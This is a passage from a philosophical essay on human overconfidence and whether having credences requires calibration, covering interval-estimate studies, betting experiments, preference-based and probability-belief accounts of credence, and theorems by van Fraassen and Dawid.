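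Random error can also make ranges miss too often. Making a 90% range too wide can add at most 10 percentage points of coverage, but making it too narrow can remove far more. People whose ranges vary randomly in width will therefore miss too often even if the width is right on average. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) measured this effect and found that it was not the main cause of the excess misses. People's ranges were too narrow on average, sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration would require.

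Soll and Klayman found that people did better when asked separately for the low and high ends of a range. They attributed this to people searching their memories twice, once for each end, and so finding more varied evidence. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe the improvement as slight.

These results make ranges the best evidence of a large bias, but ranges are probably the worst guide to people's credences. *The Case for Overconfidence Is Overstated*, an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, points out that a range can be almost certain to contain the truth and still be useless. The population of the United Kingdom is certainly between 1 million and 1 billion, but in ordinary conversation "60 to 80 million" is much more helpful. People may give a helpful range even when an experimenter asks for a 90% range. According to the essay, people's 90% ranges usually contain the truth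 only 40% to 60% of the time, and their ranges hardly change when the experimenter asks for a different level of confidence.

If someone would give the same range whether asked to be 50% or 90% sure, we can't infer from the range that they have a credence of 0.9 that it contains the truth. This fits the earlier finding by Seaver and others that people did far better when they gave probabilities for fixed values than when they gave ranges. But giving the same range at both levels can't explain all of the error, because Alpert and Raiffa's students gave ranges that were too narrow even at the 50% level.

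Some evidence also suggests a real bias in how people weigh what they know. *Known Unknowns* (2015) found that asking people to consider what they didn't know lowered their confidence mainly where they had been overconfident. We would expect this if people neglect missing information, but random error in their reports gives no reason to expect it.

The evidence that people neglect reasons against their answers is weaker. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that in the second experiment by Koriat and colleagues, writing down an opposing reason improved calibration but reduced overconfidence by only 2 points, which was not statistically significant. A later replication found no effect.

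### Staking money on an answer

All of these results depend on what people say about their confidence. People may use the percentage scale in their own way, saying "90%" when their credence is 0.75. Gigerenzer and colleagues mention a critic, Norman Anderson, who called overconfidence "largely meaningless" for this sort of reason. To find out whether people are as confident as they say, researchers can look at what they are willing to do.

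Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Knowing with Certainty*, combined the two methods. In one experiment, they asked people which of two causes of death was more common in the United States and had them state the odds that their answer was right. Odds avoid the crowding at the top of a percentage scale, where there is little room between 99% and 100%. These were the results for the main levels of odds:

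| Stated odds of being right | Correct if well calibrated (%) | Actually correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50 | 53 |
| 2:1 | 67 | 64 |
| 5:1 | 83 | 70 |
| 10:1 | 91 | 66 |
| 50:1 | 98 | 68 |
| 100:1 | 99 | 73 |
| 1,000:1 | 99.9 | 81 |
| 10,000:1 | 99.99 | 87 |
| 100,000:1 | 99.999 | 92 |
| 1,000,000:1 | 99.9999 | 90 |

People were well calibrated at even odds and not far off at 2:1, but their accuracy hardly rose between 5:1 and 100:1. For random error alone to explain their accuracy at 100:1, their average credence in the answers to which they gave those odds would have to have been about 0.73, which would mean a very large error in the reports.

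Many people have little feeling for odds of a million to one, so the researchers began a later experiment by explaining carefully what such odds mean. Participants were still far too confident. The question-selection objection also applies here, since some causes of death seem more common than they are because they get much more news coverage than others. But uneven coverage would explain why people's credences were wrong without showing that those credences differed from the ones they reported.

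The researchers then offered participants a game. For each answer a participant had given odds of 50:1 or more, an experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones, then put it back. The participant would pay a dollar if the answer was wrong and receive a dollar if the chip was red. The chance of a red chip was 1 in 51, so the game was worth playing only for someone who expected to be wrong less often than that. Most people agreed to play. In the experiment on causes of death, participants were wrong about 10% of the time even when they gave odds of a million to one. A player who was wrong that often would lose an average of 10 cents per question and win back only 2.

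Bets like this are better evidence about credence than reports alone, because having something at stake gives people a reason to consult the confidence they would act on. The bag also helps clarify what the number means. If players had meant "50:1" only as "fairly sure", they could have noticed that the experimenter was much less likely to draw a red chip than they were to be wrong, and turned the game down. Many philosophers also think that a readiness to bet is part of what a credence is.

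The players' willingness to play the game is hard to reconcile with what Gigerenzer and colleagues found. Their students thought that about 7% of the answers they were certain of were wrong, and someone who thought that should have refused to play. Perhaps the players, unlike the students, never estimated how often they were wrong. In that case, their decision to play reflected their confidence in the individual answers, which is the confidence the argument is about.

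People may also bet for reasons other than credence. Chip Heath and Tversky argued that people sometimes prefer to bet on themselves even when they believe the odds are worse. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* gives the example of a woman who thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing in the top half on a task, but would rather bet on that than on a lottery with a 70% chance of winning. To infer her credence from her choice, a researcher would have to know how much she values being in control. The paper describes experiments that estimate this by comparing people's choices under different conditions.

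Bets can make people seem less confident than they are, since a cautious person may turn down a bet that they think is slightly in their favour. Starmer and colleagues (2014) compared stated confidence with the prices people put on bets on their own performance. Stated confidence showed the usual hard-easy effect, but the prices implied that people were underconfident in general. Correcting for attitudes to risk reduced the underconfidence without removing it. So bets don't always confirm that people are overconfident, though underconfident credences would be badly calibrated too.

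Neither complication easily explains why people accepted the chip game. Caution would have made them less willing to play, and they would have had to like betting on themselves enough to outweigh losses several times larger than their likely winnings. Some may have played for fun, or doubted that the researchers would take their money. But if their credences were accurate, they agreed to a game they expected to lose.

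## Does any account of credence require calibration?

None of the main accounts of credence requires people to be well calibrated to have credences. Some do require coherence, which people often fall short of too. Some philosophers conclude from this that people don't have credences of the kind that formal theories describe. That conclusion would threaten the argument from human overconfidence.

The person in the earlier worked example said they were 90% sure of each of 50 answers and got 35 (70%) right. An account of credence requires calibration only if it implies that this person can't have had a credence of 0.9 in those answers.

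### Credences as betting rates

On the betting account, a person's credence is the rate at which they are willing to bet. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, define it as follows. A bet on a proposition has a price and a prize, which the buyer wins if the proposition is true. The bet is fair for someone who is willing to take either side of it, as buyer or as seller. Then:

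credence = price of the fair bet / prize

So someone has a credence of 0.9 that absinthe is a liqueur if they would either buy or sell, for 90 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if it is.

The overconfident person can meet this condition. If they pay 90 cents for a one-dollar bet on each of their 50 answers, they spend $45, win $35 and end up $10 poorer. They would have done better to offer less, but on this account their credence depends only on what they were willing to pay.

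The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, one of the account's main defenders, required only that betting rates be coherent, which means that they follow the rules of probability. Suppose someone pays 90 cents for a dollar bet on rain and 30 cents for a dollar bet against it. They have spent $1.20 and will get back $1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and de Finetti proved that anyone whose betting rates break the rules of probability is open to one. An overconfident person can avoid this. If they would pay 90 cents for a dollar bet on their answer and 10 cents for a dollar bet against it, the two bets together cost exactly what they return. Someone who knows more about absinthe can expect to win money from them, but nobody can be certain of winning without knowing the answer.

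A person can also be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.5 to each of eight propositions about a playing card: that it is a heart, that it is not a heart, and likewise for the other three suits. Whichever card turns up, exactly four of the eight are true, so the person is perfectly calibrated. But their credences in the four suits add up to 2 instead of 1, so they would pay $2 for four bets, one on each suit, that are sure to return only $1 in total.

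There are good reasons to doubt that a credence is just a betting rate. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, points out that someone who refuses to bet on religious grounds can still have credences, including a high credence that people who bet go to hell. Rabinowicz and Eriksson observe that whether someone would accept a bet depends on how confident they would be after being offered it, which may differ from how confident they are now. For example, someone may think it very unlikely that they will be offered a bet today, but they would become certain of it if offered a bet on that very proposition. More realistically, a stranger's eagerness to bet against a horse may make someone less confident that the horse will win, since the stranger may know something about it.

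This sort of interference doesn't explain why people in the chip game staked money on answers they were much too sure of. Seeing that an experimenter was willing to bet on their mistakes should, if anything, have made them less confident, but most of them still played.

### Credences derived from preferences

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who pioneered this approach in the 1920s, thought betting was basically the right idea but money was a poor measure. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people enjoy gambling for its own sake. He therefore replaced money with a scale of how much a person values different outcomes, built from that person's own preferences.

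The method starts with a proposition that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. If they don't mind which of two prizes goes with heads and which with tails, although they want one prize more than the other, their credence in heads is 0.5. That coin then fixes the scale. An outcome lies halfway in value between two others if the person is indifferent between having it for certain and tossing the coin for the other two. Once the outcomes have values, any other credence follows. Suppose a person is indifferent between an outcome worth *a* for certain and a gamble that gives them an outcome worth *b* if a proposition is true and one worth *c* if it is false. Then:

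credence in the proposition = (*a* − *c*) / (*b* − *c*)

If *b* is 100, *c* is 0 and *a* is 90, the credence is 0.9.

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, went further in 1954 and derived credences and values together from axioms about preference. On his account, someone who would rather win a prize if A is true than win the same prize if B is true is more confident of A. Many such comparisons can determine a number for a person's confidence. For example, a person may regard 1,000 lottery tickets as equally likely to win. Their credence in an answer is 0.9 if they don't mind whether they get a prize if the answer is right or if one of the first 900 tickets wins.

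Savage proved a representation theorem. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give its general form: if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a unique set of probabilities, and in effect a unique set of values, on which those preferences maximise expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability of that result.

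The axioms concern only how a person's preferences fit together, not whether their beliefs are true. An overconfident person's preferences may fit together perfectly. On every question, such a person might prefer winning a prize if their answer is right to winning it if one of the first 800 tickets is drawn, yet get only 70% of the questions right.

The theorem does guarantee coherence, because the probabilities in it obey the rules of probability. So if having credences meant having preferences that satisfy the axioms, nobody could have incoherent credences. Ramsey seems to have moved towards treating coherence as part of the theory. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gives up his earlier view of subjective probability as something psychological. He instead treats it as a requirement of consistency within a theory on which people choose whatever has the highest expected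 utility.

People's preferences break the axioms in predictable ways. One of the best-known cases comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer getting one million dollars for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options. Savage's axioms don't allow removing a shared part to reverse the preference.

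The argument relies on Sarah Lichtenstein's calibration experiments. She and Paul Slovic also found that people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a bigger prize, but then put a higher price on the second bet.

So if we took the theorem as a definition of credence, most people would have no credences. The overconfident person would then not be a counterexample to the claim that credences require calibration, but the reason would be that their choices don't fit together as the theorem requires, regardless of how often they are right.

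### Objections to the preference account

Meacham and Weisberg consider several ways defenders of the account could weaken it. One is to say that people's preferences approximately satisfy the axioms and that the resulting probabilities approximate their credences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that rival theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, describe people's choices better at the same level of abstraction. Everyone already knew the parts of the approximate version that remain true, for example that people tend to stake more on what they are surer of. That is a fair complaint against a theory meant to define credence precisely. But the argument from overconfidence doesn't need a precise definition, and what everyone already knew may be enough for it.

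Another option is to say that the probabilities are the credences a person would have if their preferences satisfied the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg object that people could become that consistent in many ways, and that we have no evidence about which one would happen. Even if we knew what people's credences would be, we still wouldn't know what they are. A third option is to stipulate that "credence" means whatever the theorem delivers. This protects the theory from these objections, but the theory may no longer be about the states people ordinarily call confidence.

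Even if someone's preferences satisfy every axiom, the theorem shows only that they can be described as having certain credences. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we could likewise describe a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also objects that nothing in the theorems ensures that the probabilities match a person's degrees of belief.

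Lyle Zynda gave the best-known version of this objection in 2000. He multiplies each probability that the theorem assigns to a person by 9 and adds 1, so that the scale runs from 1 to 10. The new numbers don't obey the rules of probability. If two propositions can't both be true and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, their new numbers are 3.7 and 4.6, but the new number for "one or the other" is 7.3 rather than their sum, 8.3. With a suitably altered rule for choosing, the new numbers predict exactly the same preferences. So the preferences alone can't show that a person's real degrees of belief are probabilities.

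Someone might object that Zynda has only changed the units, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* builds on Zynda's idea by asking when two such descriptions are equivalent. It concludes that some descriptions that yield the same preferences still differ psychologically.

Two people could accept all the same bets even though only one of them is overconfident. Suppose both are right about 70% of the time on some kind of question. One has a credence of 0.9 in each answer but, being cautious, makes choices as if it were 0.7. The other has a credence of 0.7 and acts on it. Only the cautious one is overconfident, but to tell them apart we would have to look beyond their choices, perhaps at what they say or how surprised they are when they are wrong.

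In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued against all accounts that define credences by preferences. They imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences but could still be more confident of rain than of snow. If such a monk is possible, credences can exist without preferences and can't be defined by them.

These objections loosen the tie between credence and choice, but none of them puts a tie to truth in its place.

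### Credence as a role, or as a basic notion

A looser account identifies a credence by its functional role, meaning its typical causes and effects. Being 90% sure that the train leaves at noon typically comes from a source such as a timetable. It usually leads a person to set out in time, to tell others that the train leaves at noon, and to be surprised if it doesn't. This role includes memory and emotion as well as betting and preference. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. Someone who looked only at these people's choices would misjudge what they believe.

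Because the causes and effects need only be typical, a person can be odd in some respects, or incoherent, and still have credences. An overconfident person seems to meet the condition if they reason, plan and react as people who are 90% sure typically do.

Calibration could enter this account through the causes, if we assigned numbers to states of confidence by how often they accompany the truth. A state that accompanied true answers 70% of the time would then be a credence of 0.7, whatever the person said or did. This account would require calibration, but only by making everyone perfectly calibrated by definition. It also can't explain why the players accepted the chip game. Their most confident answers were right only about nine times in ten, so their credences would be around 0.9 or lower, which is too low to make the game worth playing. To explain their choice, we have to assign the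 number at least partly by what the state leads people to do.

An account could still require a looser connection with truth, for example that credences usually respond to evidence. Interpretationism, the view that people have the beliefs and desires that best make sense of their behaviour, may require more. But a person who is right 70% of the time when 90% sure, and less often when less sure, is responding to evidence fairly well.

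Eriksson and Hájek drew a different conclusion from the failure of the preference accounts. They proposed that credence is a basic notion, which we can understand through its connections with evidence, choice and chance but can't define in other terms. On this view, having a credence of 0.9 is just being confident to that degree. Because the view doesn't define credence, it doesn't define it in terms of calibration.

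This doesn't quite settle the matter, because a state that has no definition can still have necessary conditions. Williamson, for instance, treats knowledge as basic, but nobody can know something false. A defender of calibration could say that credence has a necessary condition too, but they would need a reason, and ordinary judgements about cases suggest that calibration isn't one. We stop saying that a friend "knew" the train left at noon once we learn that it didn't, but if the friend was 90% sure of things that often turn out false, we still say that they were 90% sure, and add that they shouldn't have been.

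### Credences as beliefs about probability

The accounts so far put the degree in the attitude, so that a person believes more or less strongly that it will rain. Moon and Jackson, in *Credence*, argue instead that credences are a kind of belief and that the degree is part of what the person believes. *Credences are Beliefs about Probabilities* states the general thesis that to have a credence of a given degree in a proposition is, fundamentally, to believe that its probability is that number. The overconfident person meets this condition if they believe that each answer has a 90% probability of being right, even if that belief is false.

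Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) give the fullest defence in *Belief about Probability*. They mean evidential probability, which is roughly how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition. They point out that we ordinarily express confidence by saying "There's a high chance of rain", which sounds like a claim about chance. Assertion also doesn't come in degrees. Someone who says that rain is very likely hasn't asserted anything more strongly than someone who says that it is unlikely. If we believe the same things that we assert, the degree must be part of what we believe.

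One difficulty is that people have different evidence. If Ann believes rain is likely given her evidence, and Bob believes it is unlikely given his, both may be right, yet they seem to disagree. Buchanan and Dogramaci answer that neither belief is about anyone's evidence, just as a child who believes it is noon has no belief about time zones. On their view, anyone assessing the two beliefs should use the evidence he or she now has, and no single body of evidence will make both beliefs true.

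A psychologist with the answer sheet has evidence that settles every question, so relative to that evidence the probability of each answer is 1 or 0. On this account, every credence in between is then a false belief, even if it belongs to a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Truth in this sense is therefore a much stricter test than calibration, and on this account people can still have credences that fail it.

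The account also explains coherence simply. Someone who is more confident of rain than of "rain or snow" has beliefs that can't both be true, because the chance of rain can't be higher than the chance of rain or snow. That person is irrational in the same way as anyone else with inconsistent beliefs, but still has those credences.

Schwarz thinks the account fails. Rudolf Carnap held that a person's credences should match what their evidence supports, and Ramsey and de Finetti disagreed. Schwarz reads even Carnap as saying what credences ought to be, not what the word means. If credence and evidence were connected by definition, the three would have had nothing to disagree about. Buchanan and Dogramaci can reply that believing the chance of rain is high differs from believing it is high on one's evidence, and that an irrational person could have one belief without the other. But in Schwarz's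 earlier example, someone is confident of a proposition while judging the evidence for it weak. It is hard to say what this person's belief that the proposition is probable could be, other than their confidence.

Schwarz suggests that we could repair the account by dropping evidence from it and saying that "the probability of rain is 0.9" is true relative to any set of probabilities that gives rain 0.9. Credence reports and reports of beliefs about probability might then be equivalent. But a belief about probability would no longer represent the world as being one way or another, so we may need the idea of credence to explain what the belief is. Schwarz also objects that the account puts too much weight on the numbers. We could measure confidence from 0 to 100, or on a logarithmic scale, because we are measuring how much more confident a person is of one thing than of another.

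### Do people have credences?

Some philosophers doubt that anything in human minds matches what formal theories call "credence". They accept that people are sometimes unsure, but deny, in different ways, that this uncertainty has the structure the theories require.

Richard Holton denies that we can form credences, because keeping a degree of belief in every proposition, and revising all of them whenever new evidence arrives, would take far more memory and calculation than people have. He thinks we instead form plain beliefs, which let us treat a question as closed. When we have a partial belief, we treat both the proposition and its negation as live possibilities. A person can think one possibility is more likely than another without assigning a number to either.

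In a 2017 paper, Terence Horgan calls it a psychological myth that people have an exact attitude, measurable on a scale from 0 to 1, towards nearly every proposition they can understand. It is hard to believe that anyone has a credence of 0.6137, rather than 0.6138, that the next pope will be Italian.

Aaron Norby argued in 2015 that degrees of belief can't explain what philosophers use them to explain, because people don't seem to have stable ones. A person's apparent degree of belief often shifts with the wording of the question, the alternatives that come to mind and the method of asking. If there were a stable credence underneath, different methods should reveal roughly the same one.

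Williamson raises the related worry that someone's answers to a long series of strange bets may fit a set of credences they made up along the way. He says we would at least want evidence that the credences didn't depend much on the order of the bets. He also doubts that people reason with credences. Someone who believes "A or B" and then learns "not A" can conclude "B". But if "A or B" and "not A" each have a probability of 80%, the probability of "B" could be anything from 60% to 80%, so the person can't work out from those two credences alone how confident to be of "B".

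The sceptics can also appeal to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic experiment, published in 1983, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination. About 85% of them judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

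Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", or "probable" to mean something like "plausible". But another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is harder to explain this way. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and had students choose a sequence of colours that would win them $25 if it came up during 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can't come up unless the shorter one does. About two thirds of the students who played for real money chose the longer sequence, apparently because it had more green and so looked more typical of the die.

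Results like these suggest that people often judge probability by how well a description fits, without consulting a stored set of credences. Their answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about the results of a health survey, 65% of people committed the fallacy when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 participants fitted each description. Norby has this kind of instability in mind.

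### Imprecise, approximate or incoherent credences

One common reply to the sceptics is that credences can be imprecise, so a person might have a range, such as 0.6 to 0.8, instead of a single number. This answers much of Horgan's objection but not all of it. The standard model of imprecise credences gives the range exact endpoints, and people seem no better able to find those in themselves. Buchanan and Dogramaci think their own account does better. Arthur Conan Doyle wrote that Sherlock Holmes was tall without saying exactly how tall, so there is no fact about Holmes's exact height. In the same way, a person can believe that the chance of rain is high without believing anything about exactly how high it is.

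However, imprecision doesn't help with the conjunction fallacy. On the standard model, an imprecise credence is a collection of probability assignments, each of which obeys the rules of probability. Every assignment makes "bank teller and feminist" no more probable than "bank teller", so someone whose credences fitted the model could never be definitely more confident of the conjunction.

Another reply is that people's credences are approximately coherent. That may be true of most everyday matters. People who think rain is likely usually think a dry day is unlikely, and they are rarely more confident of rain than of rain or snow when they see the two options side by side. But it is hard to say how close to coherence is close enough, and most people in the Linda experiment ranked the probabilities in the wrong order, which can't count as a small departure.

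The simplest reply is that credences can be incoherent. A student could be 20% sure that Linda is a bank teller and 30% sure that she is a feminist bank teller, just as a person can hold two plain beliefs that contradict each other. Savage's theorem can't assign these credences to the student, but the accounts based on functional roles, on a basic notion of credence and on beliefs about probability all allow them. So does de Finetti's, since a person can offer betting rates that expose them to a sure loss. The students in the die experiment also acted on their mistaken ranking, as we would expect if it reflected their confidence.

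This reply seems right, but Norby can accept that credences could be incoherent and still ask what makes a constructed, shifting judgement a credence. The answer may have to be modest, because a credence that a person forms when asked a question, and relies on for the next few minutes, can explain what they do in those minutes but not what they did last week or what they would say if the question had been worded differently.

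### If the sceptics are right

The damage to the argument from overconfidence depends on which sceptic is right. If Horgan is right that people lack exact credences, the damage is very small. A person whose credence is around 0.9 is badly calibrated if only 70% of the answers they give with that credence are true, whether "around 0.9" starts at 0.85 or 0.86.

If Norby is right, overconfidence is mainly found in the judgements that people construct when questioned. The argument could still use those judgements if people also act on them, as the chip players did, but it would then show only that short-lived states of confidence can be badly calibrated. A defender of calibration could reply that a state must last longer to count as a credence, although that doesn't require the state to match the truth.

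Holton's view is the most serious challenge to the argument from human overconfidence. If people have only plain beliefs and partial beliefs without numbers, the figures they give psychologists don't report a degree of belief that could be compared with a frequency. We could still ask whether people are right more often about what they think more likely, since that needs only an ordering, but not whether being right 70% of the time is too low for how confident they were. People would then lack credences in the sense the argument needs, so they couldn't be an example of creatures with badly calibrated ones.

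Even if people have no credences, the conclusion that credences don't require calibration would stand, because it doesn't depend on human examples. The ideal chooser in Savage's theory has exact and perfectly coherent credences, but the axioms allow that chooser to start with strange assumptions and be wrong about most things. Human overconfidence would no longer illustrate the point, but the accounts of credence would support it directly. The main change for language models would be that finding a model has no credences would not show that it lacks something people have, since people would be reasoning and acting under uncertainty without them.

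## Is calibration a standard for credences rather than a condition on having them?

Calibration is a standard for judging credences, and poorly calibrated credences are still credences. It is probably not the most basic standard, though, because people can sometimes improve their calibration by moving their credences further from the truth.

A false belief fails the standard of truth, but it is still a belief, and we can call it mistaken only because it is one. It is like a bad chess move, such as leaving the queen where an opponent can take it, which still counts as a move. Sliding a rook diagonally doesn't count as a move at all, because it breaks the rules that determine what a move is.

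Something can score badly on a standard either because it fails the standard or because the standard doesn't apply to it, and we can't tell which from the size of the error. Someone who gives 90% to answers that are right 70% of the time is overconfident. A device that prints random confidence figures might have just as large a calibration error, but nobody would seriously call it overconfident.

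### Ramsey's toadstools

In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey measures the strength of a belief by its effects, roughly by how far the person is prepared to act on it. He treats how strong the belief should ideally be as a separate question, which he takes up only later in the essay.

Ramsey's example is a man who, whenever he sees a yellow toadstool, forms the opinion that it is unwholesome. Ramsey takes this habit as given and asks how confident the man should be. He answers that the man's degree of belief should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

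Suppose 30% of yellow toadstools are unwholesome, and that eating a wholesome one adds one unit of pleasure while eating an unwholesome one takes away three. Eating them makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance of an unwholesome one is below 25%. A man with a credence of 0.1 who finds 100 of them will eat them all, gaining 70 units from the wholesome ones and losing 90 from the rest. With a credence of 0.3, he would leave them alone and be 20 units better off. We can explain why he eats the toadstools by his credence of 0.1 and why he shouldn't by the frequency of 30%, but we couldn't give both explanations if a credence had to match the frequency.

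Ramsey applies this standard to habits because a habit has a success rate, while a single opinion is only true or false. He groups cases by what the opinion is based on, which in his example is the colour of the toadstool. Calibration experiments instead group answers by how confident people were, whatever their reasons.

### Van Fraassen's argument from possible calibration

In *Calibration*, Bas van Fraassen (1983) distinguishes whether an attitude is reasonable from whether it is vindicated. For example, we can judge at once whether a decision to see a play is reasonable, given the reviews, the price and the alternatives, but whether it is vindicated depends on how good the play turns out to be. He connects the two with a minimal rule that a decision is unreasonable if nothing that could happen would vindicate it.

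The Dutch book argument has this form and counts not losing money as vindication. Van Fraassen uses calibration instead, and tries to show that people can be well calibrated only if they follow the rules of probability.

Van Fraassen checks each sort of event separately because, as the playing-card example showed, someone can be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense while breaking the rules of probability. In that example, this would mean comparing the person's credence of 0.5 in a heart with how often a heart turns up over many cards, which is about a quarter of the time.

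A small set of forecasts can also make perfect calibration impossible. If there is only one forecast, the frequency of truth must be 0 or 1, so any credence in between will miss it. Van Fraassen therefore imagines adding more and more cases to which the person would give the same credences. He proves that calibration over the enlarged set could come as close to perfect as we like if and only if the credences obey the rules of probability.

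Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 that it will rain all day, 0.3 that it will be dry all day, and 0.6 that one or the other will happen. Over any number of similar days, the proportion with one or the other equals the sum of the two separate proportions. But this person's 0.6 is 0.1 more than the sum of the other two credences, so at least one of the three must differ from its frequency by more than 0.03, whatever the weather.

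The person who is right on 70% of the answers they are 90% confident in passes van Fraassen's test, because 90% of those answers could have been right. Their credences are reasonable in this minimal sense, but they are not vindicated. This is possible only if people can have badly calibrated credences.

Abner Shimony gave a similar argument in 1988. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), James Joyce objects that both arguments rest on strong assumptions that have little to do with being rational. Van Fraassen has to assume that we can group each proposition with as many others as we like, all logically independent and all given the same credence. This is natural for rain on different days, but if someone is 90% sure that absinthe is a liqueur, it is less clear what the other propositions would be or why the rationality of that credence should depend on them.

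### Dawid's theorem

The statistician Philip Dawid proved a stronger connection between coherence and calibration in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A coherent forecaster who keeps learning how earlier forecasts turned out is certain of being well calibrated in the long run.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability every evening for an event on the following day. Let yᵢ be 1 if the event on day i happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let qᵢ be the probability the forecaster gave it, using everything known the evening before. Someone then picks out days to check. If n is the number of days checked so far, the frequency and the average forecast on those days are:

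frequency p = (sum of yᵢ over the checked days) / n

average forecast q = (sum of qᵢ over the checked days) / n

The theorem is that, if the number of checked days grows without limit:

P(p − q → 0) = 1

Here P is the forecaster's own probability. We can pick the days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew beforehand. If the rule could use the results, we could check only the dry days, and the frequency of rain would be zero whatever the forecaster had said. If we check only the days with forecasts very close to 30%, the theorem implies that the forecaster is certain it will rain on about 30% of them.

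The proof uses the fact that qᵢ is the forecaster's expected value for yᵢ. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, the gap between the two is therefore zero on average, given everything that has happened before. The gaps are like winnings in a fair game with small stakes, where the average winnings approach zero in the long run.

A finite example shows how strong this expectation is. Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.9 to each of 1,000 events, regards them as independent, and sees 700 of them happen. Then:

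expected number = 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 9.5

distance from expectation = (700 − 900) / 9.5 ≈ −21 standard deviations

By this person's own credences, the chance of such a low number was less than one in 10⁶⁰. Yet they had credences throughout. The calculation relies on this, since both the expected 900 and the standard deviation come from the credence of 0.9. If the result showed that they had never had that credence, they would have had no expectation for the result to contradict.

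A sensible person would have stopped saying 90% long before the thousandth event, but Dawid's theorem raises a problem for doing so. A coherent forecaster has already taken the record into account in each forecast, so correcting it again for the same record would be incoherent. Coherence also requires forecasters to give zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, though this could happen to anyone. Dawid concludes that we shouldn't always insist on coherence.

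In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane replied that the theorem is less troubling than it looks, because it assumes that forecasters never forget anything relevant and have settled in advance how they would respond to every possible piece of evidence, which nobody can do. Kadane also stressed that coherence is a weak requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will probably be wrong within a week.

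Kadane's forecaster illustrates why the theorem can't show that calibration is a condition on having credences. The theorem is about what coherent forecasters are certain of, and they can be certain of something false.

It also limits the use of calibration as a standard. Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that long-run calibration gives no grounds for preferring one coherent opinion to another, since every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is sure of being well calibrated in the long run. That is right from the forecasters' own point of view, but an outsider who has seen 700 of 1,000 events happen has grounds for preferring someone who said 70%.

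### Problems with calibration as a standard

Whether someone counts as well calibrated depends on how we group the cases. Suppose it rains on half of all days in a town, but a wet day is followed by another 80% of the time. Someone who says "50%" every evening is perfectly calibrated over the year. If we check only the days that follow a wet day, the same forecasts are 30 points too low. Dawid makes this point with a forecaster who learns the base rate and repeats it.

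Smaller groups expose more of these mistakes, but it is hard to say when to stop dividing. If we also group by wind, pressure and the date, each group contains a single day, and then only forecasts of 0 or 1 can match the frequency. Ramsey would group the days by whatever the forecaster's opinion is based on. That is a sensible choice, but people often can't say what their opinions are based on, so an experimenter usually couldn't apply it.

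Rewarding calibration can also encourage people to misreport their credences. Suppose a forecaster has said "80%" on nine days and it has rained on seven of them. The forecaster is now 95% sure of rain tomorrow. Saying "95%" would leave the 80% group with rain on 78% of its days and start a new group with a single forecast, which is bound to miss by at least 5 points. If the forecaster says "80%" instead and it rains, that group will have eight wet days out of ten and the record will be perfectly calibrated. Given the forecaster's own credence, the expected calibration error is 0.5 points for the false report and about 3 for the honest one.

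Seidenfeld objected that short-run calibration scores give forecasters an incentive to ignore some of what they know and report the safer frequency of a larger group. Dawid thinks this cheating works only to a limited extent, because the false forecasts may still turn out to be miscalibrated when someone checks a different selection of days. The objection is also evidence that credences are not simply whatever numbers match the frequencies. The forecaster in the example is 95% sure of rain but reports a different number to look calibrated, so the reported number is not the forecaster's credence.

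*The calibration question* (1984) argues, more radically, that the long-run standard is irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any event. It proposes treating calibration as a feature of a person's whole body of opinion, and shows that every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated in this sense. This avoids the problem of grouping but has a serious drawback. A coherent person could be 90% sure of many things of which only 70% were true and still count as well calibrated, so we would need another word for that failing.

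### Judging credences by their accuracy

Joyce argues that we should judge credences by their accuracy. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false.

Joyce explains the idea with Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guesses and estimates. Someone who guesses how many hits a baseball player will get is trying to name the exact number, and any other number is wrong. An estimate is better the closer it is to the actual number, so if the player gets five hits, an estimate of three was better than an estimate of two. An estimate of 3.27 hits can be sensible even though it is certain to be wrong, because it is unlikely to be far off. Outright beliefs are like guesses, while credences are like estimates of whether a proposition is true, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

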